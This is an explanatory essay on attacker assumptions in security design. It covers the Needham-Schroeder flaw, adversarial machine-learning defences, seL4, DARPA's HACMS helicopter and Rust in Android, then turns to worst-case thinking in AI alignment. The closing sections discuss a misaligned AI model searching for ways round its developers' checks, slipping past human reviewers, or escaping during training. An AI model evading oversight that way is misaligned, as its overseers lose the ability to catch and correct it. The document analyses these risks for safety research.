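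### An attacker who controls the network

A protocol is the sequence of messages through which people establish who they are talking to or agree on a key, and it can be insecure even if its ciphers are good. Bellare and Rogaway think that most security flaws in cryptography arise when designers build protocols out of sound components. To study these flaws separately from weaknesses in the cipher, researchers assume an attacker who has complete control of the messages but cannot break the cipher.

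This attacker comes from *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, in which Dolev and Yao (1983) considered public-key encryption. Each user publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a matching private key that decrypts those messages. Dolev and Yao accepted that this usually defeats an attacker who only listens, but they were concerned with a "saboteur" who can obtain every message on the network and then impersonate users or alter what they send. The saboteur is also a legitimate user, who can start a conversation with anyone and may be contacted by others in good faith.

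*The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes the version that became standard, in which every message between honest users passes through the attacker, who can read, change or redirect it. An attacker without the right key learns nothing from an encrypted message but can still store it and send it to somebody else. Ruling out codebreaking makes attacks much easier to search for, because every attack is then a series of simple moves, such as copying, forwarding and re-encrypting, which a computer can try in every order.

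Because of this simplification, a proof against the Dolev-Yao attacker can miss real attacks. Researchers proved one protocol secure in a model of this type and later broke it by attacking its cryptography, which the model had left out. Such a proof therefore does not replace a proof in the two-message game, whose attacker may use any mathematical weakness in the cipher.

### The flaw in the Needham-Schroeder protocol

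In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a public-key protocol that became a standard example of what assuming a network attacker can reveal. It was meant to let two people, Alice and Bob, confirm that they are talking to each other. The full protocol also includes messages for fetching public keys from a server, but the important part has three steps.

Alice picks a random number, encrypts it and her name with Bob's public key, and sends him the result. Bob decrypts the message, picks his own random number and sends both numbers back, encrypted with Alice's public key. Alice recognises her number and concludes that Bob has answered, since only he could have decrypted her message. She then returns Bob's number, encrypted with his public key, and he concludes by the same reasoning that he is talking to Alice. They now share two secret numbers, which they can use to protect the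 rest of the conversation.

Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who could copy, alter, replay and forge messages on any line, and they warned that protocols like theirs are prone to subtle errors that do not show up in normal use. Needham helped to analyse the protocol again in the late 1980s, but the method considered only trustworthy participants and did not reveal the flaw.

In 1995 the computer scientist Gavin Lowe found it by letting the attacker be a legitimate participant. Suppose Alice has an ordinary reason to contact a third user, Mallory, who is dishonest.

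| Step | Sender | Receiver | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Mallory | Alice's name and number | Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory, posing as Alice | Bob | Alice's name and number | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Alice, by way of Mallory | Alice's number and Bob's number | Alice |
| 4 | Alice | Mallory | Bob's number | Mallory |
| 5 | Mallory, posing as Alice | Bob | Bob's number | Bob |

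Mallory can't decrypt Bob's reply in step 3, so he passes it on to Alice. She decrypts it, finds her own number as expected, and assumes the other number is Mallory's. In step 4 she follows the protocol and sends that number back to Mallory, who uses it to convince Bob that he shares two secrets with Alice alone. Lowe pointed out that if Bob is a bank, Mallory can use these secrets to order a transfer out of Alice's account.

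Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the reply in step 3. Alice, who expects to hear from Mallory, would see the wrong name and stop. The next year he gave a small model of the protocol to a program that tries every possible sequence of moves. The program found the attack on the original version but none on the repaired one, and Lowe then proved that the result held for networks of any size.

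The flaw had been public for 17 years, in a protocol only three messages long that experts had studied closely. Mallory needs no special skill, money or computing power to exploit it. Earlier analysts had assumed that the attacker controlled every line but had not considered that Alice might willingly talk to the attacker, although Dolev and Yao had written that assumption down 12 years before Lowe. The assumption is realistic, since a bank clerk in Hastings robbed a housewife who was a customer of the bank. This is better evidence for letting the attacker make every permitted move than for giving the attacker exceptional abilities. People who list likely attackers can forget the dishonest partner, but a program that tries every permitted move will eventually test that case.

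### Mass surveillance and RFC 7258

Rescorla and Korver's 2003 guidelines gave internet engineers a comparable written rule, which was to assume an attacker who could read everything on the network. Ten years later, most web pages were still sent unencrypted, and anyone who insisted that somebody might be reading all that traffic could sound paranoid.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, collected communications in bulk, partly by tapping international cables. That October the *Washington Post* reported that the agencies had also tapped the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Messages that were encrypted on the public internet could travel unencrypted over those links, because the companies had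 regarded them as their own.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's main technical standards, responded in May 2014 with RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, a short document by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. It defines pervasive monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance that collects the content of communications or data about them, such as who contacted whom. Calling this an attack is a technical judgement, which applies whether the watcher is a criminal or a government with good intentions. The RFC asks designers to reduce such monitoring where they can and to be ready to explain how they took it into account. A standard can satisfy the RFC without providing perfect protection, as long as it makes monitoring considerably more expensive.

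Encryption could do that with few resources. When Google switched Gmail to encrypted connections for all users in 2010, its engineer Adam Langley reported that encryption accounted for less than 1% of the processor load on the machines involved and required no new hardware. Website owners also needed certificates, which prove that a site is what it claims to be. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began to issue them free and automatically in late 2015. By early 2017, about half of the pages people loaded in the Firefox browser were encrypted. Readers did not have to learn anything or change their behaviour, unlike the people whom Herley's experts had asked to memorise 100 random passwords.

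Supporters of the strictest assumptions like this example. It is a good one, but it is a single case, and nobody counts the paranoid assumptions that turned out to be false. Encrypting the web would probably have been worth the small effort even without the NSA, because the same encryption stops a thief on a café's wireless network. Even with encryption, an observer can usually see which sites a person connects to, and a government can demand data from the companies at either end. The engineers could reasonably assume an attacker who watches the whole network mainly because almost everyone could use the defense they chose.

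### Tests of machine-learning defences

Machine-learning researchers began assuming a strong attacker after years of responding to weaker ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how spammers in 2005 started hiding their text inside pictures to evade filters that processed only text. Filter makers added software to extract text from pictures, and spammers then covered the pictures with random specks to make the text harder to extract. Biggio and Roli want designers to anticipate such attacks by attacking their own systems before release.

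They recommend including an attacker who has perfect knowledge of the model, including its training data, learning method and final parameters. The results should give an upper limit on the damage that less knowledgeable attackers could do. They also suggest measuring performance as attacks get stronger. An image classifier that makes fewer mistakes than another on ordinary pictures may get worse much faster when somebody alters them, and a buyer who saw only the ordinary scores would then choose the wrong one.

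The upper limit is only as good as the attack that produced it, and researchers who test their own defences may not look very hard for the best attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference. All nine supposedly resisted attackers with full knowledge of the model, though none came with a mathematical guarantee. The three researchers broke six completely and a seventh partly, while keeping to the rules each paper had set.

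The seven defences stopped the standard attack from finding pictures that fooled the model, but those pictures still existed. A standard attack calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the model's error. This set of directions is the gradient. The attacker changes the picture a little in those directions and repeats the process. Some of the defences rounded the pixel values or altered the picture at random before passing it to the model, which made the gradient useless or misleading. Athalye and colleagues got around this by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, or by averaging the gradient over many random alterations. The two defences that did not depend on disrupting the gradient had both trained the model on altered pictures.

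Evtimov, Cui and colleagues criticise much of this research in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), but they agree that attackers who knew how high-scoring defences worked have consistently defeated them. The same has happened with language models: in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report that adaptive attackers defeated most of the recent defences they examined, including many that had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests.

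### Whether such attackers are realistic

Critics object that hardly anyone attacks machine-learning systems in the way these tests assume. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They examined the scenarios researchers used to justify studying invisible changes to images, and found no realistic one in which the changes had to be invisible. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

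Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar view after examining machine-learning systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model would act on it. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system. A system therefore gains some protection if it stops answering after several suspicious inputs, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

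Some tests give the attacker unrealistic access. Software that detects malicious programs typically converts each program into a list of numbers, such as counts of particular bytes, and a model classifies the list. Mohaisen and Chen (2019), in *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One*, object to attacks that alter the list directly, because a real attacker would have to alter the program. A program altered to match the new list might no longer run, which would make it harmless. Researchers can fix this by requiring, as Biggio and Roli do, that a disguised malicious program still work, which an attacker can achieve by inserting instructions that the computer never executes.

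*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI systems in industry. It asked what outsiders could access and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied types of attack. All six were possible in some systems, but researchers had often overstated what attackers could do. Only 4.1% of respondents described a system in which outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs to it, as an attack with full knowledge requires, while 34.6% described one in which outsiders could submit inputs without seeing inside the model.

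The assumed number of queries was also unrealistic. Most published attacks that worked without a view inside the model needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. Companies more often allowed no queries at all (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 15%) or an unlimited number (about 15%). Most papers on corrupting training data assumed that the attacker could change 10–30% of it, while respondents tended to take either a large share of their data or none of it from public sources.

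These percentages are somewhat uncertain because the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and social media, and at least a fifth of respondents skipped some of the relevant questions. More importantly, respondents described the access their companies intended to give. Kerckhoffs's point about captured equipment applies here, because a dishonest employee or a thief may obtain a model the company meant to keep private. Nearly half of the respondents also said they started from someone else's model and trained it further. If the original is public, an attacker can study it in detail and try the resulting attacks on the company's version.

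Researchers who use the strong attacker have a more basic reply, which is that the test checks whether a defence does what its designers claim, however likely an attack is. Athalye and colleagues tested the claims made for those nine defences and found that most were false. A designer who claims to resist attackers with full knowledge can't defend that claim by pointing out that such attackers are rare. Testing with a weak attack would also have ranked the defences badly, since those that merely confused the standard attack scored well alongside those that had made the model more robust.

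This is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace the tests with easier ones. It is a weaker defense of researchers who introduce their work with a story about self-driving cars, because that story is a forecast and Gilmer and colleagues were right to examine it. Passing an image test also doesn't show that a system is safe from weaker attackers. A car could resist every permitted change to the pixels and still drive past a sign that a teenager had pushed over, unless the test's rules also included that attack. In the two-message game, a proof against the strongest attacker does cover weaker ones, because the strongest attacker can do everything with an intercepted message that an ordinary eavesdropper can do, and more.

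## The case for removing assumptions instead of ranking attackers

Stronger pixel attacks would never have exposed the assumption that stop signs stay upright. Some engineers therefore start with their own argument that a system is safe and look for its load-bearing assumptions, the beliefs that would invalidate the argument if they were false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in 2017 in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded. Coral, a security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so hard to write. Coral uses "ordinary paranoia" for the skill of imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each of them. She thinks the rarer skill of defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions matters more.

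### The password file

Coral's main example is a computer that has to check its users' passwords. The simplest design keeps all the passwords in a file. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines a thief trying to read the file and moves it to a specially protected part of the disk. But few people use the code that protects that part, so its bugs may go unnoticed. The thief may also find a way to read the disk without going through that code.

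Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it whenever somebody logs in, so it must keep the key somewhere. A thief who can steal the file may be able to steal the key too.

Coral would rather not store the passwords. A one-way hash function turns a password into a string of characters, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the password from it. The computer stores only the hash. When a user logs in, it hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file can't log in with what it contains, because the computer would hash the stolen hash again and the result wouldn't match.

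The designer can also add a salt, a random string for each user that the computer stores beside the hash and mixes into the password before hashing. Without salts, a thief can hash each likely password once and compare the result with every user's entry. Salts force the thief to repeat the hashing for each user, so testing a million likely passwords against a million users takes a trillion calculations instead of a million.

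| Design | Assumption it removes | Assumptions it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the file | None | Nobody reads the file; the code that hides it works |
| Encrypt the file | The file by itself stays unread | Nobody gets both the file and the key, or tricks the computer into decrypting the file |
| Hash the passwords | The file stays unread | Nobody can reverse the hash; users choose passwords that are hard to guess; nobody reads a password while the computer is checking it |
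| Add a salt | Nobody has hashed the likely passwords in advance | The same as for hashing |

Coral adds the salt in case a weak password gets through, but the salt mostly protects against attacks on many accounts at once. A thief who wants one particular account still needs only a million calculations, and "password" will be among the first guesses.

Amber doesn't see why hashing is anything more than a cleverer version of her own trick. Coral answers that a computer with an encrypted file can still recover the passwords, so the designer has to keep the wrong people from making it do so, whereas a computer that stores only hashes can't recover the passwords for anyone. Yudkowsky would still restrict access to the file, as a second line of defence in case somebody has secretly broken the hash function.

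### Seven hidden keys

Coral asks Amber why she doesn't go further by encrypting the key with another key, hiding that one somewhere else, and carrying on until there are seven keys. Amber feels this would be silly but can't say why.

The dialogue gives no figures, but some invented ones make the reason clear. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing any one key. If the seven thefts were independent, the chance of stealing them all would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that lets the thief read the entire disk, and with it every key. The total risk is

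0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.02,

which is about 200,000 times the first estimate. That estimate depended on the keys failing independently, an assumption that is easy to miss because nobody had stated it.

With the same figures, the risk is 11.8% with one key, 3.0% with two, 2.1% with three and 2.0% with seven. Amber's feeling was right, and so was her view that two keys are better than one. Extra keys can also increase the risk, because each hiding place needs more code, which may contain a flaw that exposes the disk. If every key after the first adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of such a flaw, three keys are best and seven are slightly worse than two.

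Yudkowsky makes the same point about an amateur who invents twenty ciphers and applies them one after another, hoping that they aren't all bad. He expects an intern at the NSA to break the result in an afternoon. He wants spare defences, but only behind one main defence that the designers expect to hold by itself, and only if the spares don't make the system harder to understand.

### Mail that was supposed to go nowhere

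Some companies sent mail from donotreply.com addresses, assuming that replies would go nowhere, and bank statements ended up with the stranger who had registered the domain. Coral thinks an ordinary paranoid would ask how likely somebody was to register the domain, decide it was unlikely, and move on to something more urgent. She would prefer the programmer to notice the assumption and stop relying on it. The company could use an address it controls, leave the original text out of bounced messages, or keep confidential material out of unencrypted email. Nobody would then need to find out how mail servers handle undeliverable replies, which Coral says she doesn't know and doesn't want to study.

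Her advice is clearly right here because an address costs almost nothing, but it is more demanding when applied to every surprise. According to Yudkowsky, the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody has shown how to steal data with it. They reason that a crash proves some belief about the code wrong, and that nobody yet knows what else the code might do.

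### Finding the assumptions

Coral suggests an exercise for finding hidden assumptions, though she warns that it probably won't work. The designer writes down why the system is safe in neutral, factual terms, without phrases such as "too hard" or "enough". For example, "Nobody can guess the password" becomes the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin flips, which have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, so a trillion guesses would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding it.

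The limit of a trillion depends on three further assumptions: the system refuses guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so these limits allow roughly 780 billion guesses.

Applying the exercise to the hashed file exposes a problem that Coral does not mention. The system can enforce a delay between guesses only while the attacker has to use the login page. A thief who has copied the file can guess on another machine. At a billion guesses a second, a trillion guesses would take 17 minutes and all 2^50 possibilities would take 13 days. A designer who stops assuming that the file stays unread must therefore also stop assuming that guesses are limited, and needs stronger passwords or a deliberately slow hash function. The 50-bit figure is also doubtful, because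 a password's entropy depends on how the user chose it, which the computer can't detect.

Military planners have a more developed version of the exercise. The US Army used to plan for the future that current trends made most likely, but this became unreliable when the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, a research institute, developed for the Army. Planners start with the plan instead, list the assumptions about the future that it rests on, and imagine each one to be false. An assumption is important if the plan would then have to change significantly.

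This test can give surprising results. The Army had spent a great deal preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces, but the assumption that it would do so was unimportant because its operations would be much the same if it fought alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important because the plan would be in serious trouble if they were not.

An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false before a chosen date. Dewar and colleagues point out that every assumption is vulnerable if no date is set. Herley saw the same problem in warnings that set no time limit.

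The RAND team found 23 assumptions behind one Army concept, eight of which were only implicit. To find such assumptions, the team recommends looking at the choices in a plan. An army that chooses to stress attack over defence, for example, must believe something about the world that makes attack the better choice. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little about an army's beliefs, since no army sets out to train bad ones.

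In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls important assumptions "load-bearing" and explains the rest of the method using the example of a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on good weather, so the host watches for a "signpost", such as a forecast of rain. Repairing an unreliable car is a "shaping action", which makes an assumption more likely to hold. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a "hedging action", which prepares for the assumption to fail. The host may also be assuming, without noticing, that the guest likes seafood.

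Dewar's planners often keep an assumption and watch for signs that it is failing, whereas Yudkowsky would remove it, as booking a table indoors removes the need for dry weather. Watching makes sense for assumptions that nobody can design away, but it is riskier against an attacker, who may hide the evidence. A thief may copy a password file without leaving a trace, for example. Dewar and colleagues warn that the signs planners watch for, which they call signposts, must not be the product of someone's attempt to mislead.

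The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar admits that the surprises it has prevented are difficult to count. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to rest on a load-bearing assumption, that the economic boom would never end. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so, leaving it too little time to prepare properly.

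### What the seL4 proof still assumes

Software provides better evidence, because engineers can sometimes prove that they have removed an assumption. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. It has about 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers specified precisely what the code should do and wrote a computer-checked proof that it does so. They also proved that no program can change another program's data without permission. Users don't have to assume that the programmers made no mistakes in the code, and on some processors they don't have to trust the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions.

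*What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's developers still take for granted. They assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for one family of processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. They also assume that the hardware works properly, that nobody has tampered with it, and that devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. For part of the argument about memory, readers have to trust the developers to have identified all the necessary conditions.

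seL4's developers acknowledge that one assumption on the list is false. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which they could leak. The model omits timing, and a program can sometimes work out another program's secrets from how long an operation takes. The proof therefore covers only the channels in the model. The developers also warn that some properties hold only on certain processors and configurations.

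They argue that stating assumptions is a strength because reviewers can concentrate on a few small items instead of checking thousands of lines of code. This is persuasive as long as somebody checks those items. A buyer who hears only that the kernel is "proved secure" may stop worrying about timing, and may then be worse off than a buyer who has heard nothing.

### The helicopter with a hostile camera

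DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this approach in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) on aircraft including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 DARPA's red team of professional attackers broke into the helicopter's original software. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* reports that the break-in took less than an hour.

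The helicopter had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for communicating with the ground and running the camera. The mission computer ran a single large program on the Linux operating system. The engineers first ran this software unchanged on seL4, inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that seL4 can isolate from everything else. They then divided the program into isolated parts and rewrote the critical ones in a safer language. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, in its own virtual machine, and expected it to have flaws. If attackers took it over, they could at most send false data to another component, which checked whatever it received, so the safety of the flight no longer depended on the camera software being sound.

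DARPA reports in *HACMS*, its own account of the programme, that the red team spent six weeks attacking the new version without success. The engineers then gave the red team control of the camera's virtual machine. The attackers already had all the source code and documentation, but they could not get out of the virtual machine. In February 2017 the engineers repeated the test in flight, with people on board. Rogue camera software tried to change the helicopter's route, and a virus from a compromised USB device tried to spread through the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

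An increase from less than an hour to at least six weeks is impressive, even though it comes from a single red team and the engineers changed many things at once. But DARPA goes too far when it claims that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that nobody had proved the whole system secure, and that the argument from the kernel proofs to the helicopter's safety was informal. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had no such proof. Cofer and colleagues also excluded radio jamming and attackers who took over an authorised user's identity, because they saw no straightforward defence against either.

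### A change of programming language

Google removed one assumption from much of the new code in Android, its operating system for phones. Programs in C and C++ can write past the end of the memory reserved for them, or use memory they have already given up. Attackers can often exploit these memory-safety flaws to take control of a device. A company can search for the flaws one by one, but it then has to assume that none remain in millions of lines of code. Since 2019 Google has written more of Android's new code in languages such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most programs that could have these flaws.

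Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust*. Their yearly number fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In November 2025, Google's Jeff Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time. He also said, according to The Hacker News (2025), that Android's Rust code had a thousandth as many such flaws for its size as its C and C++ code. Google had to withdraw Rust changes only a quarter as often, so the safer language also seems to have saved work.

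Google was judging its own programme. The thousandfold difference also compares new code with old code, whose flaws people have had much longer to find. The yearly number would have fallen somewhat anyway, because old code becomes safer as people repair it. But a drop of more than three quarters in five years is hard to explain without the new languages.

The same figures also show the limits of removing a single assumption. If the counts and percentages refer to the same set of flaws, Android had about 70 flaws of other kinds in 2019 and perhaps as many as 160 in 2024. Rust can't help a programmer who forgets to check whether an app has permission to read the user's contacts. Using Rust also means assuming that the compiler is correct and that programmers get the sections they mark as "unsafe" right by themselves.

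### Why this does not require an almighty attacker

Designers who remove assumptions grant the attacker one particular power at a time, after they have found a way to make it harmless. None of these designers assumed an all-powerful attacker. Coral lets the thief read the password file but not reverse the hash function. The HACMS engineers gave the red team the camera but not an authorised user's identity. Lowe's repair of the Needham-Schroeder protocol likewise made it safe even for someone who talks to a dishonest partner.

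Designers who remove assumptions can also avoid some arguments about how capable the attacker is. Coral argues that rare faults become dangerous when something searches for them, even if the searcher is no genius. Yudkowsky recalls a similar disagreement about measuring the growth of an AI system that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed, because the system could suspend itself after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. He wants a design to be safe even if the AI gains "total cosmic powers" in a millisecond.

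His proposal removes the assumption about speed but adds the assumptions that the system measures its own improvement correctly and that the suspension works. He acknowledges that the system might fail because of some other mistake, but he considers that better than a system that does harm even when it works as intended.

### Which assumptions to remove

Some assumption always remains. seL4's developers acknowledge that even a perfect proof depends on facts about the physical world. For example, a cosmic ray can change a computer's memory. It is still worth removing the assumptions one can, but a design should not be judged by the number that remain, because a single assumption, such as "the hardware works correctly", can cover a chip that may contain billions of transistors.

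Coral concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one. An argument's strength depends on the probability that all its assumptions are true. Two independent assumptions that are each 99% likely will both hold about 98% of the time, which is better than one that is 90% likely. But if a design needs both A and B, removing B and changing nothing else can't weaken the argument, because P(A and B) is never greater than P(A).

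Removing one assumption usually means adding another. A designer who hashes passwords no longer needs the file to stay secret but does need the hash function to be irreversible. This is an excellent exchange because thieves often steal password files and very seldom reverse a good hash function. That judgment relies on facts about real attackers, like those Anderson collected from banks. Dewar's method explicitly depends on such facts, since it requires planners to identify which assumptions are vulnerable as well as which are load-bearing. An engineer who can remove only one assumption out of ten still has to consider who might exploit the other nine. Removing assumptions therefore reduces the need to rank attackers but does not eliminate it.

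### Whether people can learn the skill

Yudkowsky doubts that many people can learn to think as Coral does. He accepts that practice helps but suspects that the deeper skill depends partly on innate talent. When Amber asks whether the exercise trains that skill, Coral says she is "wildly guessing". The dialogue offers little evidence beyond Coral's experience. She also claims that people without the security mindset always fail to secure a complex system. Herley would ask what could refute this, since anyone who succeeded could be said to have already had the mindset.

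People often don't need unusual talent to use a method that removes an assumption, though inventing one may well take it. The Boeing engineers who did most of the work on the helicopter were not specialists in mathematical proof. A programmer who writes Android code in Rust gets the compiler's protection without having to imagine any attacks. Coral partly accepts this, since she wants ordinary paranoids to learn the standard solutions, ask a professional to check their reasoning, and listen to the answer.

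Amber also accuses Yudkowsky, through Coral, of stealing Schneier's term for a new idea. Coral admits that the division into two skills is Yudkowsky's, but maintains that security professionals already use "security mindset" to include the deeper skill. The Princeton post about donotreply.com supports her. Schneier's definition, though, is closer to what Coral calls ordinary paranoia, and she uses his ant farm as an example of it.

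The choice of words matters mainly because Schneier's reputation comes with them. An engineer can share his habit of looking for failures and still refuse to remove an assumption because the change would cost too much. Schneier's objection to worst-case thinking also applies to assumptions. Someone who wants to spend a year removing one should be able to say how likely it is to be false and how much the work will cost.

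## Whether anything is searching for the flaw

An assumption can be more likely to fail when something is looking for the case that breaks it. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral illustrates this with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer never intended. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is only one input in 10²³⁰⁰.

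If a billion inputs arrive every second, and nobody chooses them with the flaw in mind, the average wait for a harmful one is 10²³⁰⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10²²⁹¹ seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A designer can ignore this flaw if harmful inputs can arrive only by chance, but an attacker who understands the program may still find one.

Coral doesn't say how, but a simplified case shows what the search requires. In this case, each input is a string of 2,400 decimal digits, and an input is harmful if 2,300 particular digits have the right values, whatever the other 100 are. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ harmful inputs, as before. The time a searcher needs depends on how few of the 2,300 digits it can check at once.

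| What the searcher can check | Attempts needed | Time at a billion attempts a second |
|---|---|---|
| One digit at a time | At most 23,000 | 23 microseconds |
| Ten digits at a time | At most 2.3 × 10¹² | 38 minutes |
| Twenty digits at a time | At most 1.15 × 10²² | About 360,000 years |
| Only the whole input | About 10²³⁰⁰ | About 10²²⁹¹ seconds |

Gruss's attack on six-digit login codes showed that checking one digit at a time takes no insight. An attacker who can read the program may need even fewer attempts, because they can see which digits matter. Designers can slow a search by making failed attempts less informative, but it is better to leave no harmful inputs at all, because then, as Coral says, it doesn't matter how much cleverer the attacker is than the designer.

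Real inputs aren't a random sample of all possible inputs either. People type names, dates and blank lines, so a flaw triggered by an apostrophe in a surname will soon turn up. The calculation applies only to flaws that ordinary use doesn't trigger.

Amber concludes that the difficulty comes from having a clever enemy. Coral calls this almost right, but thinks it comes from optimisation, meaning any process that systematically favours some outcomes over others. An enemy is one such process, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether training an AI system is another.

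### Six reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, notes that researchers who try to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended aims often assume that things will go as badly as possible. He thinks they do so for several different reasons, which they often confuse. Mary Phuong, who commented on his ideas, suggested separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to work on the cases in which they do.

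The six reasons call for different answers to somebody who says that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that is far-fetched" | Belief or choice of work |
|---|---|---|
| Something is searching for the bad outcome | It would be a strange event, but something is selecting for strange events of that kind | Belief |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | It is quite likely, and we should discuss how common the bad cases are | Belief |
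| People plan too optimistically | Earlier plans that looked this safe have often gone wrong | Belief |
| A general solution would be more useful | Perhaps, but a solution to this case will also work in easier ones | Choice |
| Effort matters most in bad scenarios | Agreed, but this is where work makes the most difference | Choice |
| Many small risks add up | It probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing | Choice |

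Shlegeris credits the point about optimism to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt and gives no reply to it, so the reply in the table is only the obvious candidate. He demands the most from a sceptic when the argument is that something is searching for harmful actions. The sceptic then has to show that nothing is selecting for such actions, that none exist, or that they are too well hidden for even a determined searcher to find.

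Researchers who want a general solution can assume a scenario that they agree is unlikely. Shlegeris compares them to the cryptographers who invented public-key encryption on the assumption that somebody reads every message. In AI research, people developing one training method assume they will have no tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. They expect to have some, but they want a method that works without them. Shlegeris would reconsider such an assumption if he were convinced that it made the problem impossible to solve, as assuming an all-powerful attacker does.

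Effort matters most when success and failure are equally likely if, as Shlegeris supposes, the chance of success, P, follows a logistic curve. On this curve, a little extra progress raises P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% but only 0.0099 when P is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. Somebody who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore look for scenarios that are worse than expected, while somebody who thinks it almost certain should look for better ones.

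The probability of the scenario itself also matters. Suppose a researcher must choose whether to prepare for a world where success has a 50% chance or one where it has a 99% chance. Preparing for the first world is the better choice only if that world has a probability above about 4%. This reasoning is about which work to do, but nobody can choose well without some beliefs about the world.

As an example of a small risk, Shlegeris describes a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI system's training data and corrupts the data. He doesn't think this is very likely, but he suspects there are about a hundred equally plausible ways for things to go wrong. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 9.5%.

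One reviewer complained that the post lists things to say when challenged without explaining any deep difference between the reasons for assuming the worst. The deep difference is in what should change the speaker's mind. Evidence that nothing is searching for a flaw should reassure someone who feared a search, but it is irrelevant to a cryptographer who wants a general solution. Confusing the reasons does the most harm when a researcher picks a grim scenario because it makes a good problem and later cites it as a forecast. Schneier's complaint about people who treat the worst outcome as certain then applies in full.

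### The training process and the trained model

Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had been confusing two of the reasons himself. His mistake concerned gradient descent, the usual method of training an AI model, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its scores on training tasks. The trained model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

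A capable misaligned model may search for ways round its checks. Shlegeris expects that if ten smart people examined everything such a model proposed to do, looking for hidden traps, the model would still come up with one they missed. Blocking 99 of the 100 strategies that would get past the developers achieves very little, because the model can use the last one. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers need a system they can strongly argue is infallible. He doubts one of Yudkowsky's more extreme scenarios, in which a model escapes during training by exploiting unknown physics, but that doubt is about how powerful to assume the model is, which is a separate question.

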